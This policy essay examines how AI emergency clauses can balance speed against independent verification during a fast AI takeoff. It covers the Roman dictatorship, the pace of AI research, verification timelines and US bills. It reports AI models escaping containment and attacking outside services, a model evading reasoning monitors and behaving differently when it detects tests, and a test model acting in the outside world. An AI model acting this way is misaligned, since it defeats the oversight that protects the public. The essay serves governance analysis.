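# Speed versus verifiability of emergency triggers under fast AI takeoff

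## What an emergency trigger is, and why speed and proof conflict

An emergency trigger is a condition that allows an official to use powers the law withholds in normal times. Foreign invasion is the classic example, and many constitutions provide for it. Legislators have begun to draft triggers for artificial intelligence as well, but outsiders may be unable to see an AI emergency, and it may be over in weeks.

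Suppose an AI developer uses an unreleased system for its own research. At the start of the month, the system runs experiments that human researchers design. Ten days later it designs the experiments too, and in the developer's own tests it breaks into well-defended computer networks. An alarmed employee sends the results to a government official. The company's managers respond that the tests were faulty and the real improvement is small. Nobody outside the company has examined the system. The official can legally order a halt, but must decide whether to do so before anyone can check who is right.

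That power would come from an AI settlement, which is a lasting set of rules in a statute, treaty or constitution on who may build, use and control advanced AI. A crisis clause is the part of the settlement that allows otherwise forbidden action in an emergency, and the trigger brings it into effect. In the US Congress such clauses exist only as proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious ones in early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

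Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, one of the federal proposals, shows what the parts look like in practice. Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) covers the July version, which she has since revised. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a company's work on a frontier model, including internal use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as escape from its developer's control. Although the thresholds are numerical, the Secretary has to judge a forecast of harm. The wording for the SAFE AI Act, another of the three proposals, is even looser. The sponsors' announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release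 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the emergency authority applies to models that "pose a serious and immediate danger".

A crisis clause usually comes with two safeguards. The first is independent verification, in which a body that neither gains the emergency power nor has to obey it confirms that the emergency is real. In the ten-day case, neither the official nor the company could be that body. The second is a fixed-term grant, an emergency power that ends on a set date unless someone renews it.

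The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets firm end dates for emergency orders but has weak verification. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. The largest developers must also retain a licensed outside verifier, which has 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary after determining that the risk is imminent. But the Secretary can act without a referral, so the same person can both determine that there is an emergency and use the emergency powers.

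### The Roman model

Separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who rules during it, and setting an end date, are old ideas. In the Roman Republic, the Senate would advise the two consuls, the chief magistrates elected each year, to appoint a dictator for a particular crisis. A consul could then name anyone except himself, and the dictator served for six months or until the task was done, whichever came first (Devereaux 2022, *The Roman Dictatorship*). Cincinnatus went home after fifteen days. Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC and finds that none of these dictators seized the state. In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Levinson and Balkin contrast this with American practice, in which the president declares the crisis and then receives the new powers, which Congress seldom takes back.

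Rome relied on the interests of the official who declared the emergency, not on independent verification in the modern sense. Ackerman (2004) points out in *The Emergency Constitution* that consuls had every reason to resist a dictatorship unless they needed one, since neither could appoint himself. The declaration was therefore itself some evidence of a crisis, and it took no longer than the Senate's debate and the consul's choice. This is the most attractive feature of the Roman design for anyone who has to act quickly.

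The six-month limit on Roman dictators was less rigid than Ackerman suggests in claiming that no dictator broke it. In *Roman Dictatorship*, van den Berge cites the legal historian Marc de Wilde's finding that six of 94 recorded dictators significantly overstayed, apparently without controversy. The working rule seems to have been that a dictator should stay no longer than necessary, and van den Berge credits a shared norm of public good faith with more of the restraint than any formal term. Devereaux adds that dictators lacked the means to take over. The other magistrates stayed in office, the tribunes who protected ordinary citizens remained outside the dictator's control, and the army was a citizen militia that no one could win over in half a year.

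The safeguards failed once those conditions were gone. After 202 BC the office lapsed for about 120 years. Sulla then revived it with an army in the city, under a law that charged him with reforming the constitution, and Caesar later held the title for life. Devereaux regards theirs as a new office under an old name. In *Dictatorship*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1926), later a Nazi, drew a corresponding distinction between a dictatorship that works within an existing constitution and one that sets out to create a new order. The Roman record suggests that a legal expiry date restrains officials who are weak in other ways, but an official who has just taken charge of the country's most capable AI system may not be weak.

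### The conflict as an argument

Three more terms make it possible to state the problem exactly. A fast takeoff is a rise in AI capabilities, driven largely by AI doing AI research, that takes weeks or months instead of years. The decision window is the time from the first sign of an emergency to the point after which action can no longer prevent the harm. Verification time is the time from that same first sign to an independent finding. The argument then runs:

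1. A safe trigger needs independent proof that the emergency is real.
2. Proof takes time.
3. In a fast takeoff the decision window may be shorter than that time.
4. So either action comes too late, or it comes before the proof.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so any way out has to weaken one of them.

People demand proof of an emergency because governments have invoked emergency powers on weak grounds or kept them too long. Rome is a partial counterexample, because it managed without such proof for three centuries by having emergencies declared by someone who had nothing to gain. The case for requiring proof may also be stronger for some powers than for others.

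Proof takes time, and the best evidence of how much is how long outside testers, inspectors and investigators have actually needed. Outside bodies start at a disadvantage with AI because they must obtain the data before they can assess it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that private companies hold most of the relevant data on capabilities and failures. Preparation shortens the wait. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so in the ten-day case an independent evaluator might already have been on site. But Hashim and colleagues report that the power to issue emergency halts would take effect almost at once, while most of the draft's other measures would wait 18 months. If the evaluators are among those measures, the government could stop a model well before it had its own people in place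 to check the reasons for stopping it.

The claim about the decision window is the most contested of the three, and it depends on the measured pace of AI progress and on how much of AI research AI can take over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that a runaway acceleration would leave institutions less time to adapt, and recommends emergency plans, faster government responses and stronger checks on power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is more sceptical. It defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks, and argues that a catastrophe on that timescale requires a chain of conditions to all hold. A system that has to invent something in the physical world must test it there, which is slow however intelligent the system is. The conditions can still be met quickly if the harm is purely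 digital, or if the means of catastrophe already exist and are guarded by a narrow permission check.

The speed of a takeoff and the length of the decision window are therefore different quantities. A system might improve enormously in ten days but still need a year to do serious damage, which would give the official time to send for inspectors. Another might improve only modestly but, having just learned to break into networks, do serious damage within days. The official in the ten-day case has the second kind of evidence, which is worse as proof.

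### Two ways to act before the proof

Both of the main proposals for escaping the conflict keep the proof and move it to another point in time.

Under provisional self-declaration, the holder of the power declares the emergency and acts at once, and someone else must then examine what the holder did. Until that review, everyone else has to trust the holder. The July version of the FRONTIER Act works roughly like this in its opening phase. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and may skip the usual notice to the company if the danger is too close. The company can then ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. Ackerman would allow an executive to act alone only until the legislature can consider the matter, which means a week if it is already sitting and two weeks at most if it is not.

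With a pre-delegated automatic response, people agree in calm conditions on what to measure, what level counts as dangerous, and what action follows when the measurement reaches that level, with no fresh decision. AI companies already do something similar voluntarily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes policies in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. For instance, a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to set trigger conditions in advance, but for decisions that people would still make, under democratic accountability. An automatic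 response removes the need to trust an official's judgment during the emergency, but it requires everyone to trust the measurement, even in the ten-day case, where the dispute is over whether the test was any good.

### Stopping power and added power

The danger of acting before there is proof depends heavily on the action. Stopping power is authority only to halt or restrict AI development or use. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, regulators could throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend its operation or order a complete shutdown, depending on the severity of the threat, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

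Added power is usable authority that the holder lacks in normal times, such as control of computing resources, surveillance or rule by decree. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, imagines an adversary using AI to attack the US power grid or financial system. Within hours the president invokes emergency economic powers, AI systems monitor all network traffic, and algorithms screen financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but Rozenshtein expects the monitoring to stay. He also suggests that the president's own AI systems may soon help determine what counts as an emergency, which would undo any separation between declaring an emergency and ruling under it.

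A halt gives the official no new power except the threat of another halt. The official could use that threat to favour one company over its rivals or to extract concessions unrelated to safety, but the threat does not let anyone read the public's messages.

The two powers are harder to separate when it comes to enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments would need to keep the option of restraining AI, and examines a plan to gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new ones. To stop AI development across a whole country, somebody has to know where the chips are. If a government builds that monitoring in advance, under ordinary law and oversight, the crisis clause needs to grant only the power to stop development. Otherwise, an official who wants an effective halt will have to ask for surveillance powers during the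 crisis.

### Two ways to be wrong

An official who decides before there is proof may fail to act in a real emergency or act in a false one.

Failing to act in a real emergency harms the public, including people in other countries who had no say in the decision. In the ten-day case, the operators of the compromised networks would suffer first, and the people who depend on them soon after. A needless halt harms the developer, which loses research time and perhaps its lead, and anyone who would have benefited from the work. Competitors may gain. A needless use of added power harms the people who live under it, possibly for years. Ackerman, writing about the detention of terrorism suspects, proposes full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency. A similar rule for developers would shift the cost of a mistaken halt to taxpayers and give officials a reason to take it into account.

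Whether to act before proof depends on how the loss from a missed emergency compares with the loss from a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss from failing to stop it, and *C* the loss from acting on a false alarm. If the action would work, acting before proof has the lower expected loss when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a missed emergency would be 50 times as harmful as a needless halt, the official should order the halt at any probability above 1 in 51, or about 2%. But an official who acts at 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Few officials would keep their jobs after many such halts, and few companies would continue to take the orders seriously.

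Granting added power changes the calculation, because *C* now includes the chance that the holder never gives the power back. Ackerman thought this the greater danger in the case of terrorism. He argued that a state survives a terrorist attack, so the main fear should be a government that is "too strong in the long run". He set aside emergencies that the state might not survive, when worrying about the long run can seem like a luxury. AI could produce either kind of emergency, and on the tenth day the official may not know which it is. If lasting emergency rule would be about as bad as the harm itself, and the grant of power would probably lead to it, the required probability rises from 2% to between a third and a half. An employee's message and a disputed test may well justify a short halt, but they are unlikely to justify granting that power.

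## How fast AI capabilities could change

At the one leading AI company that has let outsiders look closely, capabilities were improving about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. That is fast, but far slower than the ten-day leap in the official's case. The argument that such a leap could happen rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### The research feedback loop

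Most AI research repeats one cycle: choose an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment and interpret the result. The loop works as follows:

1. A laboratory sets its best AI system to work on that cycle.
2. The system finds ways to get more capability out of the same chips, such as a better training method.
3. The laboratory uses those methods to train a stronger system, or to run more copies of the existing one.
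4. The research now goes faster, and AI can take over parts of it that people used to do. The cycle then repeats.

IFP, a US think tank, divides the skills needed for AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth trying. It finds clearer evidence of AI progress in engineering than in research taste. As long as people have to choose the experiments, they limit how much AI systems can speed up AI research.

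The loop does not have to accelerate, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further improvement takes more work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, captures this contest in a single number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

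Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a laboratory can match an old model's performance with half the computing power. Research input is the labour and computing power used to find improvements. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of research input brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency then roughly doubles the AI labour those chips can supply. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than the extra difficulty of the next one slows it down, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 11% less time if *r* is 1.2, 29% less if *r* is 2, and 19% more if *r* is 0.8.

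Even an accelerating loop can be slow at first. If efficiency initially doubles every 141 days (sixfold growth a year) and *r* is 1.2, the doubling time takes more than two years to fall to 50 days. A jump within weeks therefore requires an *r* well above 1, or a large boost when AI takes over from human researchers. Such a boost is plausible because a laboratory could run a great many copies of the AI at high speed. In Davidson's illustrative curves for *r* above 1, software improvements rise sharply five to eight months after full automation.

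Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from past returns to research that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how large the effect would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Assuming that AI has already automated the research, they guessed that there was about a 60% chance the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance it would compress more than ten. Six weeks would then contain, on average, over a year of progress at recent rates in the ten-year case, and about four months in the three-year case.

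### What the measurements show

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The very largest may have taken more, as a commenter pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. If better algorithms drive progress, capabilities could jump without new data centres, whose construction outsiders could see.

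The table converts the sixfold rate into the growth an official would face over 18, 45 and 90 days. The 45- and 90-day periods match the limits on emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act. The tenfold pace is assumed only for illustration.

| Pace of progress | 18 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 1.09 times | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| Twice that pace | 1.19 times | 1.56 times | 2.4 times |
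| Ten times that pace | 2.4 times | 9 times | 83 times |

AI capabilities change little during an 18-day wait for more evidence if progress continues at its ordinary pace, but if progress is ten times faster, the system an official is inspecting may be obsolete by the end of the wait.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the updated plot. At that rate, a ten-hour horizon becomes a thirteen-hour one in 45 days. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates.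 When ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3.

METR's older tasks had also become too easy. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were already unreliable in May 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. In one test, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This test measures research taste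 directly, and the result counts against expecting AI to automate its own development within months.

The laboratories' own figures on how much research AI does are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. For every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that this measures running time, not discoveries. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour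 research tasks without help. They were good at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

According to IFP, Anthropic has published results in which its models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar five to seven days. IFP also notes that leaders at both companies expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, while METR forecasts, using a simple model, that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

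### Has the loop already started?

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

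Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if only algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments has not sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

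Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, warns that simply extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the same reasoning, labour would have to speed up more than a hundredfold for overall progress to go ten times as fast on the same chips, as in the tenfold row of the table.

A rival explanation for the doubling involves no feedback loop. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later, and such a gain would not compound. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this explanation some support, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning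 models. METR's researchers credit AI with most of the continuing speed-up, but they base this on evidence that readers cannot check. The doubling is therefore better established than its cause, which makes it hard to predict whether another doubling will follow.

### Why efficiency is not danger

A 1.25-fold gain in efficiency lets a laboratory train an equally good model with 20% less computing power. The laboratory may use the gain to cut costs rather than to build a more capable model. Even if it does train a better model, efficiency figures don't measure what that model can do.

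Capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Time horizons have this problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid rise on a chart may therefore be a small step in difficulty, and the reverse can also happen.

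Danger also tends to rise sharply at thresholds, since a modest improvement can supply the last missing step of a network attack. It also depends on which systems the model can reach. In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. That emergency did not require a sudden rise in efficiency, because the models already had the skills and the barriers around them failed.

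### The case for a slower takeoff

Computing power is the most obvious limit on the loop. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on the chips it owns, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cotra's calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, and if it cannot, adding more AI researchers would achieve little.

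Many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so some past measured efficiency gains depended heavily on growing computing power. Davidson accepts that this makes a runaway loop less likely, because the stock of chips would hardly grow during one. But he thinks the distortion is small if companies measure their gains every few months, before compute grows much. In his hypothetical example, correcting for it cuts a yearly gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. He is guessing about how companies record their gains, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

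Training a model from scratch takes months, so there seems to be too little time for several generations within six weeks. Eth and Davidson treat this as a serious bottleneck but think laboratories could work around it by training a finished model further, giving it better tools, or shortening the training runs. If efficiency has risen tenfold, a laboratory can reproduce a ninety-day run in nine days, but the resulting model is no more capable than the original. Training time therefore makes a long series of large leaps within weeks unlikely, but one large leap can still happen when a run that began months earlier ends.

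The work that humans still do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works at most twice as fast, because the other half remains. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues for similar reasons that a surge in code need not bring an equal surge in research, though colleagues dispute his assumptions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) writes that extrapolating from benchmarks would give the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while OpenAI's and Google's data on real internal work imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively.

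That gap should lower confidence that AI will soon run a laboratory alone. METR's finding could still be right, because a tool that often fails can speed up people who check its work, and because Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead.

Other sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that organisations take up powerful technologies slowly, however fast the technologies improve. Tests on ordinary office work support this view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Slow uptake would delay AI's effects on employment and economic growth. It offers less protection against the emergencies a crisis clause is for, because a laboratory can adopt its own system the day it finishes training and an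 attacker does not have to wait for the rest of the economy.

### Inside the laboratory and outside it

Progress inside a laboratory can follow a different timetable from progress in released models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one step up. The acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. This may explain why Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, as IFP reports.

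Kaplan's charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scores markedly higher than the best Claude model on sale, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a company held back such models for six months and then released the newest, the public would see capabilities jump in a day even though research had progressed steadily. A real jump inside the company could also stay hidden from the public for months, which would be worse for a regulator.

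Companies may not recognise a threshold as they cross it. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models had posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the first sign of an emergency may go unrecognised until much of the decision window has passed.

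### How long an official would have

If the emergency is the research loop, present evidence suggests a window of months. At twice the earlier pace, 90 days would yield about six months of progress. The window could shrink to weeks once AI does nearly all the research, which the companies forecast will happen while any law passed now is still in force. Shrinking to weeks would still require a strong loop or a very large boost from automation, and Davidson and Houlden's one-in-five estimate for the ten-year case is a reasonable guide to how seriously to take that possibility.

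It is already plausible that officials would have only a few weeks to respond to a dangerous capability in a new model. Anthropic's last three internal models came one to two months apart, so an official who learned of a dangerous skill in one of them might have four to eight weeks before a stronger successor existed. If the model can already attack networks and has a way out of containment, as OpenAI's did in July, the official may have only days or even hours. The official in the ten-day case has to plan for this shorter window because they do not know how well the company has contained the system.

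## How long independent verification takes

Evaluators who already work inside an AI company could probably confirm or rule out an emergency within three weeks, which can fit into a decision window of four to eight weeks. A body that starts from outside would need roughly two to six months, which is usually too long for that window. Both are too slow if the model has already escaped.

### The five steps

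Verification has five steps: noticing a warning sign, reporting it, getting access to the model and its records, testing, and judging the results. The ranges below are rough estimates, because few such checks have happened and companies publish little about them.

| Step | Verifier already inside | Verifier starting from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0–2 days | 1–4 weeks |
| Reporting | 0–1 day | 3–15 days |
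| Access | 0–1 day | 3–12 weeks |
| Testing | 3–10 days | 2–6 weeks |
| Judging | 1–5 days | 1–4 weeks |
| Total | 4–19 days | 52–197 days |

The total for outsiders assumes that someone notices the sign within a month, which may be optimistic. METR raised its doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models only in November. When OpenAI's models broke out of their closed environment in July, Hugging Face, one of the targets, published the first account, and OpenAI published its own five days later.

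Outsiders lose the most time getting access. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September and have until 31 December to hire external auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. At least three months can therefore pass after the accord before any auditor has to start work. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that government agencies can't use classified intelligence to assess a model without clearances and data-sharing arrangements, which do not yet exist in usable form.

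Testing times have ranged from days to months. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that OpenAI was by then giving some testers only days with its newer models. The check that followed a June 2026 order against two Anthropic models took 18 days. Release schedules set the two OpenAI figures, so they reflect how long the company was willing to wait, not how long testers needed. Testers would still face time pressure under a framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The government would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but, as Khan notes, the developer could release the model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline.

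Judging the result is quick only if people have already agreed on what counts as dangerous. Khan finds no accepted way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement (the research loop). Definitions can also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not settled how to define the incidents it covers.

Showing that a model can do something dangerous is much quicker than showing that it can't. In the ten-day case, a verifier who repeats the network test and sees the system break in again has settled most of the dispute in a few days. If the system fails to break in, the verifier has learned much less. After *n* independent failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, so thirty failures are compatible with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt. At those odds, an attacker who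 could try a hundred times would almost certainly get in. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of outside verifiers, concedes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for an official who wants to lift a halt than for one who wants to order it.

### Four kinds of trigger

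The amount of work left for a verifier depends on what sets off the crisis clause.

| Trigger | Earliest signal | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the model exists | Misses models whose strength comes from better algorithms |
| Capability tests | Days after the model is ready | The test may be faulty, or the model may underperform |
| Rate of progress | Weeks or months after an acceleration begins | Measurement error hides all but large changes |
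| Reported incidents | Hours or days after the event | Misses dangers that have not yet caused an incident |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. To estimate it, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that. About 32,000 of them would take 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold above which New York and Illinois call a model "frontier". The inspector can check the estimate against purchase records and electricity use, and can predict when the run will cross the threshold, which makes compute the only trigger that can give a warning before the model exists.

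But compute has become a weak guide to danger. At that threshold, New York and Illinois would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including, by Kaplan's account, some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the AI law think tank LawAI, listed only xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, as publicly known frontier developers.

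Legislators could lower the threshold, but better algorithms would soon make the new one too high as well. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a laboratory can match a 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. At ten times that pace, it needs only 47 days. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower ceiling of 10^24 operations, with official approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, since models could otherwise keep improving below the ceiling. Compliance with this restriction is far harder to verify than a count of operations. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and are somewhat reassured by their estimate that only thousands or tens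 of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, and a prepared verifier can run them in days. A badly designed test can make a model look more capable than it is, which is what the managers allege in the ten-day case. Poor tools, poor instructions or the model's own behaviour can make it look less capable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be. A dangerous result is still good evidence once the testers have ruled out cheating, because a model can't otherwise display a skill it lacks.

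A trigger based on the rate of progress would respond directly to the research loop, but modest accelerations are hard to detect. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 in 45 days, and if progress were twice as fast, it would grow by a factor of 1.7. If each measurement has a random error of 25%, the error in comparing two of them is about 35%, which is larger than the roughly 30% difference between those outcomes. Progress at ten times the usual rate would be unmistakable, because the horizon would grow more than thirteenfold, but by then the official would have lost six weeks. Companies could also keep their best models out of the measurement.

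The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to a trigger of this kind. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to AI development. Limits on inputs look easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but have no accepted unit for measuring capability.

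Incidents need the least interpretation because something has already happened. In October 2026 a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The applications were far from catastrophic, but they showed a model in testing acting on the outside world. An incident trigger works badly when a dangerous model has so far been well contained or has kept its activity hidden. It also depends on the company to report the incident.

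### Reporting deadlines

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Only California's was in force in December 2026, and its deadline for reporting incidents is the longest of the three.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|---|
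| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Federal, FRONTIER Act (July version) | Proposed | 72 hours |

New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that many of the Illinois duties will not begin until 2028. In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

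When the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. In the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses reasonable belief. Under that wording, managers can't put off the deadline forever by insisting that a test was faulty, because the facts count as well as their opinion.

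But neither law would require an incident report in the ten-day case. Both define four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury resulting from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A system that breaks into networks on its testers' instructions meets none of these definitions. Even OpenAI's July breakout might not qualify unless the models had used deception or someone had been hurt.

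The July version of the FRONTIER Act was broader. It counted loss of control, deception of the developer and unauthorised access to model weights even when nobody was harmed. It would have covered the July breakout but still not the ten-day case, where the system has not escaped. The alarmed employee could have used the bill's reporting channel, which was open to the public, but the bill would not have protected them from dismissal.

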